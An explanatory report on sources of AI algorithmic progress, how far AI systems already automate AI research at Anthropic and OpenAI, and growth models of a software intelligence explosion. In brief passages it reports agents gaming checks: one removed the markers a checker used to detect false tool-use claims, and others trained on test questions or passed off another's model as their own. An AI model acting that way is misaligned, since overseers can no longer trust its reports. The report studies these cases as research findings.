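Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced the estimated 22,000-fold improvement in software between 2012 and 2023. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together overstated their combined effect. It predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

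The researchers then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A transformer without most of the later refinements improved with compute at nearly the same rate as a modern one. So the refinements reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every scale, while the benefit of switching to transformers grew with the size of the training run.

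These curves, extended to the computing budgets of 2023, imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and everything else together 2.6. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and by that measure the two changes that depend on scale, transformers and the Chinchilla rule, account for 88% of the gain.

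The measured yearly rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose transformers were 10 times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 100 times as efficient at the scale of 2025, and nobody invented anything in between. A comparison with LSTMs would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, but a comparison with the transformers of 2018 would show none. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar case in which the same series of models improves by 63% a year against one baseline and not at all against another.

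The experiments were small, with models of at most 29 million weights, and Anson Ho points out that the result for LSTMs extrapolates a trend across five orders of magnitude of compute. Even if the true difference between the two curves were a quarter larger or smaller, the two changes would still account for most of the gain. However, the study included no experiments with data, and it stops in 2023. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen later techniques from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 that the study leaves out.

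Better data is the other likely source of the missing improvement. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times as efficient. Anson Ho finds that hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar, and thinks data accounts for much of the gain. Companies also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars by August 2025. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score on one benchmark as two model families from 2023 with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter who found this took it as a sign of better algorithms, but Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on some 20 times as much text from books.

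### If compute stopped growing

On a simple reading of Ho and colleagues' figures, better software adds about 0.3 of the 0.55 units the best models gain each year. If training compute stopped growing, progress would continue at a little over half its usual speed.

Given the findings on scale, that is too optimistic. Part of the 0.3 probably came from running larger models on ideas that researchers already had, and that part would disappear if compute stopped growing. New ideas would also be harder to recognise. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good in small tests and fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that some methods look worse in small tests but would perform better at a scale nobody can afford to try.

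Progress would probably not stop, though. Anson Ho notes that models improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than scale does. If new algorithms were banned but compute was not limited, developers could still get more out of their old algorithms by running them on more chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes scale-dependence as moderate evidence that such a ban would not work.

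How this affects automated research is less clear. Estimates of how much progress extra research effort produces come from years when compute was also growing fast. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from the added compute.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* makes a general argument for gradual change. He argues that before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to transform the world very quickly, somebody will build a slightly worse one. That AI will already be extremely useful, so people will use it, and economic growth will speed up before the more powerful system exists. Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

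In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the world economy doubles in four years. That means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, and would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. The takeoff is slow only compared with a jump that gives no economic warning.

The record of language models fits his argument fairly well. In late 2025 the ten best models came from several companies and were within about 0.2 units of one another on Ho and colleagues' scale, which is less than five months of progress. No company had a large lead, at least among released models. The pace changed in 2024, when the yearly gain of the best models roughly doubled, from about 0.35 units to 0.69. That is a big change, but competitors could see it in published scores and respond to it.

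World output is a poor warning sign if a company keeps its best model for its own research, because the model might greatly speed up AI development while barely affecting economic statistics. Christiano's test works best when developers sell their models soon after building them.

### Does anything slow the climb?

Byrnes's position implies that progress is gradual only when it depends on something that is slow to supply. The transformer, for example, was a sudden advance. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the scale of 2017, when it was introduced, it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM. But its effect on the world was gradual, because companies had to buy chips, build data centres and collect text. Most of that effect came later, as the training budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year.

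Byrnes expects a method that would need very little compute and would not get its abilities from human text. If he is right, the need for compute and human text, which slowed the transformer, would not slow its successor. The remaining delay would come from the research needed to turn a first version into a good one.

Byrnes draws on Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given everything available in 2017 except its AI, could plausibly get close to that year's best results in three years. On this view, people quickly come near the limit of what a method can do with the hardware and data available. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports this. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30%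 a year. If researchers use up a method's easy gains that fast, a new method that needs little hardware could go from its first version to nearly its best within months. Christiano would not agree that there is such a method left to find.

Byrnes calls the evidence from language models weak, and says that he has never trained one. He first estimated the saving at 3- to 5-fold, then raised it to 10-fold after readers sent him examples of newer techniques. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counted some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, sees their utilization fall from 60% to 40%, and then restores it to 60%, its engineers may record a 1.5-fold improvement in software, although the company is only getting the full benefit of its new chips. Such double counting could explain part of the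 difference, but Amodei can also see results that his company doesn't publish.

For language models, Christiano's argument is stronger, because chips, data and experiments all take time and several companies are at a similar stage. It is unclear whether a new method would have its own bottleneck. Greenblatt suggests the most concrete one, which is that the first version would be so inefficient that it would need a large company's data centre.

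### A small group with a new method

If there were no such bottleneck, a discovery by people could be as abrupt as a jump in a training run. A few researchers would find the new algorithm, make a small number of improvements, and have a system far beyond any other. People would have led every step, but outsiders would have had few steps to observe.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says the most important work is being done by researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their code. He thinks that once the method was known, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could train a superintelligence. A government that watched every large data centre would learn little about them. He also expects the new AI to learn an unfamiliar job as a person does, without engineers adapting it to each industry. That would remove much of the period of growing commercial use that Christiano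 relies on for a warning.

Oversight could be easier if the method beat language models only in very large runs, just as the transformer's biggest gains appeared only with more compute. The group would then have to ask a large company for chips, and many more people would find out. The danger is greatest if the method works well on a few machines, because outsiders might have the code and still see no reason to treat it differently from hundreds of other small experiments.

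AI systems, rather than people, might discover the new method. Byrnes expects language models to be only useful tools in the search, like a search engine or a software library. Chan and colleagues provide some evidence against that view, reporting that AI systems have beaten human experts on an AI safety research problem and, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. If AI systems made the discovery, the same abrupt change would come by the self-modification route.

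## How much of AI development do AI systems already do?

AI systems can already run small training jobs by themselves, but people still make most of the decisions about what to research. That choice is one of four parts of AI development that AI systems can take over, along with the scaffold, the weights and the training code. A developer can test a new scaffold within hours, while new weights take at least a short training run. A change to the training code affects every model later trained with it, and the choice of what to research determines whether the rest of the work is worth doing.

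### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own software. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for practical software, so Zhang's group used tests and a process that resembles evolution instead.

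The process starts with one agent, a language model with fixed weights inside a simple scaffold that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with good scores, and has it change its own scaffold in response to tasks it failed. The new agent then attempts a set of programming problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive even when it scores below its parent, because a change that doesn't help immediately may lead to one that does. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, up from 20% for the first agent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

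The improvements were sensible but modest, and a good programmer could have added any of them. Later agents could view part of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a problem and choose between them, and keep a record of what had already failed. The model's weights never changed, and people had fixed the rules for selecting and testing agents, so the process could only get more out of an existing model. One agent also cheated when the group used the same process to try to stop agents from claiming to have run tools they had not run. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checker used to detect false claims.

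### Agents that train models

PostTrainBench, which Ben Rank and colleagues published in 2026, tests whether an agent can change the weights of another model. The agent gets a small pretrained model and ten hours on one H100 chip, and tries to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. It has to find or generate its own training data, choose a method, write the code and run it, without suggestions from people.

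The models trained by the best agent scored 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for the versions of the same small models that their developers had post-trained for general use. Agents did better when the target was narrow. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at calling software functions correctly, against 67% for Google's own version, but Google had to make its model useful for many purposes, while the agent could train for a single test. Some agents also trained on the test questions, or downloaded a model that somebody else had already post-trained and submitted it as their own. The agents date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do much better. The test doesn't cover pretraining, and it gave agents ten hours on one chip, a tiny fraction of the computing power a leading company uses.

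Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, published in 2025, has already helped to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on. A person gives AlphaEvolve a program and a way to score it. Gemini models propose edits, and AlphaEvolve runs each new version and includes the best ones in its prompts for further edits. AlphaEvolve improved a program that decides how to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. The new version made these multiplications 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that they took up only about a twentieth of that time. DeepMind called the gains moderate and wrote that improvements took months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

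Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measures a similar skill each time it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

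Anthropic points out that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have already spent years optimizing the code for large training runs, so the test does not mean that Claude can make Anthropic's real runs 52 times as fast. AlphaEvolve's 1% is a better guide to how much improvement is still possible there. The test is more useful for comparing models, because every model started from the same code and worked towards the same goal.

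### Code and working time

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code that are never merged. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because Anthropic can't trace the origin of every line and some of the remaining code comes from other automatic tools.

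The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but the two baselines can't be exactly equivalent because output had already begun to rise in 2025. The company says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

A July note from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, suggests how large the overstatement could be. AI systems might use more than twice as much code as a person for the same function. They might also be speeding up the writing of low-stakes code by more than 20 times. Nobody would have written that code before, and it might be only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. If seven of every eight lines were of this kind and worth 10% as much as an ordinary line, the eightfold increase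 in code would amount to a 1.7-fold increase in value.

Some of the additional work is useful, though. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the company gained the fixes but did not save four years of labour.

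Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

OpenAI reported a similar change in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a day. Until June, the agents' total had been below the staff's. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agent hours and human hours are not equivalent, since an agent may work much faster than a person or spend the whole hour on a mistake.

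The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI was also the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's supply of chips had grown over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents. A less direct sign is that researchers asked fewer questions in the internal channel where they get technical help from other teams, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI could find no other human-run channel that the questions had moved to.

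OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for a lot of human help, and over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

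### How much of the work AI leads

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of who is in charge of a project. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore proposes tracking the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance and collaboration to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction, and people only supervise.

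In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and did none of the work fully autonomously, according to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In February, Claude had led less than 1%. Chan and colleagues date the same rise from March, which would make it faster.

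To produce the measure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of automation. The method covers far more than programming, but it relies on a Claude model to judge work done by Claude models. If Claude tends to overrate its own independence, the percentage will be too high. A constant bias would distort the trend less than the percentage itself, but a new version of the judge could have a different bias.

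The jump from 1% to 26% means that people at Anthropic stopped managing the details of a large amount of work within half a year. It doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful, because a small gain in ability could move many tasks from one level to the next in the same few months. For example, an agent that needs one correction a day instead of two might move from collaborating to leading.

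### Choosing what to try

Research requires judgement about which questions to ask and when to give up on an answer. Anthropic's strongest example of AI doing some of this is an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, which asks whether a weaker model can reliably train a stronger one. The question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score for a method is

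share of gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The gap is between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of it in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% by proposing hypotheses, designing and running experiments, and sharing their findings. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or a little over $22 an hour. Two researchers would work about 80 hours between them in an ordinary week, so the agents had about ten times as long. That extra time may explain part of the difference, but a company can buy agent hours much more easily than it can hire researchers.

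The agents' methods did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The rule gave the agents a clear number to improve, as in R1-Zero's training on mathematics.

A smaller test measured judgement within ordinary projects. Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Several Claude models suggested a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion as better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025.

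Because Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly, it repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well. The models' suggestions then won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that every decision belongs to one of these two groups, and that q is the share of bad choices. The model would beat the researcher in

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of cases. This exceeds half only if q is above 0.68, so researchers would have to take a wrong turn in more than two-thirds of their decisions before it made sense to let the model choose every time. Used as a second opinion, the model could still be valuable, provided that the researcher could tell which of its suggestions to accept. The improvement from 51% to 64% suggests that this kind of judgement is getting better, but it comes from the group of cases that favours the models.

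OpenAI's records suggest that researchers still delegate little of the planning. The company sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs were among those that grew most, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. A plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out, so this share would understate the importance of any planning that agents do. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

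Anthropic argues that AI could speed up progress a great deal even if it never developed good research judgement, because big new ideas arrive years apart and researchers spend the time in between scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. The history of algorithms only partly supports this. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the measured gain in training efficiency up to 2023 to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Agents could now do much of the experimental work behind the Chinchilla rule, but no AI system has yet produced anything comparable to the transformer.

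Tests outside the AI companies also give reason for caution. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

### From faster work to faster progress

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. It reviewed internal data on computing, staffing, and released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI,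 though other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

The main measurement uses an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which puts many benchmarks on a single scale like the one Ho and colleagues built. The speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, while *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as the twelve months before October 2025. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

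Data on unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue this from public models alone.

Outsiders can't check most of the case for a doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That included the reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, so its judgement deserves more weight than a company's own survey, but other researchers cannot repeat the analysis. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public knowledge of this kind of automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

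In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August 2026 report that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra believes that Anthropic has also crossed a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires the pace of progress to roughly double, with AI as a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said only that it might meet this threshold imminently.

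Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than a doubling of the researchers' output, because part of the progress comes from adding chips. On Ho and colleagues' figures, better software accounts for about 54% of the yearly gain. If AI speeds up only that part, by a factor k, overall progress doubles when

0.54k + 0.46 = 2

so k is about 2.9, close to Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Software research also needs chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, in the sense that the pace of software progress depends on the square root of each. With compute unchanged, labour then has to become about 2.9² times as productive, or roughly eightfold. She allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup and gets a range of 4 to 9. Since faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, she thinks the figure needed today may be about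 10. Anthropic staff informally report that the newest internal models speed them up by about 12 times.

Other estimates of the required speedup vary widely. METR's July note puts it at around 3.5, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests about 5 and cites another group's model that implies about 8. Anthropic had earlier estimated that it would need roughly ten times the gain it was then observing, which Redwood took to mean about 40. How surprising METR's result is depends on which estimate is right. If it is 5, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March would already have brought Anthropic close to a doubling. If it is 40, even the twelvefold gain that staff report now is far too small for a doubling, and METR must have overestimated either the speedup or AI's part in it.

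### Does an improved system make better improvements?

A rising benchmark score can't show that self-improvement is recursive, because the original version might have made the same later improvements given more time.

A fair test would give the old and new versions the same job. Researchers would take the original system, A, and the system that A produced by improving itself, B. They would then ask each to improve identical copies of a third system, C, with the same computing budget and number of attempts, and measure the results on tasks that neither had seen. The ratio

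gain that B produces in C ÷ gain that A produces in C

would be above 1 if self-improvement had made B a better improver. Both need the same starting point because early improvements tend to be easier. Suppose A raises its own score from 20% to 30%, and the resulting system, B, then raises its own score from 30% to 35%. Progress seems to have slowed. But if A could have raised the score from 30% to only 32%, B is the better improver, and the problem has become harder.

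Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment many times, since one lucky edit can decide the result of a run. To claim that the process was recursive over several generations, they would need to show that B's successor did better than B on the same job.

Small experiments with scaffolds have met part of this standard. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer, a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, and ran it on its own code. With GPT-4, the rewritten optimizer did better than the original at improving programs for tasks it had not seen, but with the weaker GPT-3.5, self-improvement made it worse. The researchers did not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model's weights stayed the same.

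Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the original agent made all the changes, so the improved agents never used their new abilities in the next round. Progress levelled off sooner and at a lower score than in the full system. This suggests that some of the improvements helped with further improvement. The evidence is limited to a few expensive runs on programming benchmarks, where fixing a bug and improving a coding agent require much the same skills.

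No public experiment has shown the same thing for a frontier model that AI systems improved through new training. Anthropic's test of training code comes closest. Each new Claude model starts from the same code and speeds it up more than the last one did, so more capable models are clearly better at improving this code. But Claude became more capable through a mix of more compute, human ideas and AI-written code, and the test does not show whether AI's contribution alone would have made the next model a better researcher.

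A company could test, at modest cost, whether AI contributions to AI development make the next model better at AI research. It would train two small models with equal compute, one using only methods that people had developed and the other also using improvements that AI systems had found, and compare them on a standard set of research tasks. By repeating the experiment several times, the company could measure the size of the effect. In practice, the two sets of methods would be hard to separate, because a person may suggest an idea, an agent may test twenty versions of it, and another person may pick the best one.

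### A loop with people in it

Claude now helps build the next Claude, and OpenAI's researchers use agents to prepare and monitor training runs for future agents. According to Chan and colleagues, Google reports that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or research ideas. AI systems therefore already help develop their successors in everyday work, though no experiment has isolated the effect of this help on the next model.

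Humans still choose the goals and approve the results, although Anthropic says the volume of code has made human review a bottleneck. AI systems do much of the work in between and have begun to manage parts of it. An estimate of human-led progress from before 2025 may understate the pace in 2026, because the same number of researchers can now test many more ideas.

Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to set off an intelligence explosion, but are probably approaching it. Their judgement predates METR's assessment of Anthropic. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled in two years, and right about the main cause, AI systems account for roughly 80% of the increase. Their contribution would then be about as large as the whole company's pace of progress two years ago.

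## Would a self-improving loop speed up or fade?

If AI systems did all the research at a leading company, each improvement in software would give the company more or better researchers. But each improvement would also be harder to find than the last, because the easiest ideas are found first. Progress speeds up if the research workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, and otherwise it fades. A strong acceleration on a roughly fixed stock of chips is called a software intelligence explosion. Most attempts to judge whether one could happen start from an equation economists use to model the growth of technology.

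### The growth model

Chan and colleagues write the equation as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of a developer's software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is effective research labour, the total research that people and AI systems do. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as much labour produces twice as much progress. If λ is lower, it produces less than that, because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

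As long as people do the research, E grows only when a company hires. Under full automation, better software supplies more labour. If a model becomes twice as cheap to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. E is then proportional to A, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting kA in place of E and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

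Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ ÷ β, which they call the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress fades.

The step from A to E is most secure when better software means cheaper copies of the same model. If it means a more capable model instead, someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume simple proportion, which they call potentially questionable. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the result a "labour explosion", because the number of workers grows without the workers becoming more intelligent. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI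 systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues work through an example that starts from the estimate by Ho and colleagues that better software currently doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

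| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Software quality (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 256 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what once took a year takes about five weeks. The automated workforce passes 100 times its original size around month 16, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

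If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take more than six years. If r were exactly 1, they would take about three years and four months.

The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how sharply. The example's λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. This is unusually high, since growth models normally cap λ at 1 on the grounds that researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. With the same r, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months if λ were 1, and after nearly four years if λ were 0.5.

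However, the example starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when the automated workforce first arrives. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model produces around 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person up to eight hours. If models reached expert level at today's running costs, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. With a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand people such companies now employ.

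The pattern in the table can't continue indefinitely. If every later doubling also took 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would happen before month 19. No real process can do that, so some limit must break the pattern first, and the frictions below are the main candidates.

### Where r comes from

When progress has been steady for years, growth in research effort must have just made up for the growing difficulty of ideas. In the model this means that λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of quality, so

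r = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort

with both rates in logarithms. If efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6. If effort has to triple as well, r is 1.

Chan and colleagues took their λ and β from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which uses historical data on three subfields of AI research. Its central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two subfields include values well below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, lists other published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess and a range of 1 to 4 from the research organisation Forethought.

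These figures could be too high. Some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from added compute, as with the transformer. Economists have also tested such equations mainly on industries that grew by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether the equations hold when the research workforce doubles every few weeks.

Other omissions push the estimates down. Most of the estimates leave out post-training and scaffolds, which have greatly improved AI models. The model also treats many mediocre researchers as equal to one brilliant one. If they are not equal, more capable AI systems would add more to research than a head count suggests.

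Some errors could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill count a field's researchers as the people who published papers in it, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. Existing estimates also measure how efficiently developers train models, but the number of automated researchers depends on how much compute a finished model needs to run. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence is weaker than most people in the debate realise, and they want experiments to replace the historical data.

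### Chips for experiments

Millions of automated researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. To investigate this, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). This is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, each is of limited use without more of the other.

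Two ways of counting compute gave opposite results for σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With compute counted as raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so labour can easily stand in for compute. With compute counted as the number of experiments a company could afford at the size of its largest training runs, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make extra researchers useless without more experiments at that scale. The results differ because raw compute became much cheaper over the decade, while the cost of an experiment at the largest scale rose faster than wages.

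The conditions for an explosion differ just as widely. If σ is above 1, the condition is r > 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the research counts. When labour and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumed in her estimate for Anthropic, r must exceed 2, which is more than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could have caused one without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

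The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they estimated research compute from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024, which put it at one-third of training compute. They applied that fraction to every company and year. A different constant fraction would leave σ unchanged, but if the fraction changed over time, the estimates could be badly wrong.

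The usual reply to the bottleneck is that researchers can predict a lot about large models from small experiments, as they did for the Chinchilla rule. AI researchers might become much better at such predictions. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing time that experiments need. That helps only if the experiments stay the same size. If the company uses the gain to build a stronger flagship model, an experiment that matches the flagship takes as much of the company's computing time as before.

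A bottleneck can also leave room for a large acceleration before it takes hold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which σ is about 0.83, so that compute and labour are mild complements. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. If the two inputs start with equal weight, the limit is

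(1/2)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1)) = (1/2)^(−5) = 32

At σ = 0.5 the limit would be only 2. The milder bottleneck, with a limit of 30, would still allow a year of progress in 12 days, so it would stop an explosion only after the situation had changed completely. The formula also treats today's mix of people and chips as the natural starting point. Applied to a company with the same chips and one slow researcher, it would imply that the company could never become more than 30 times as fast, however many people it hired, but real companies have far exceeded that.

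Companies can also use the revenue from better models to buy more compute, a slower loop described in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). This loop already operates inside AI companies, though new data centres take much longer to build than new software.

### Research that only people can do

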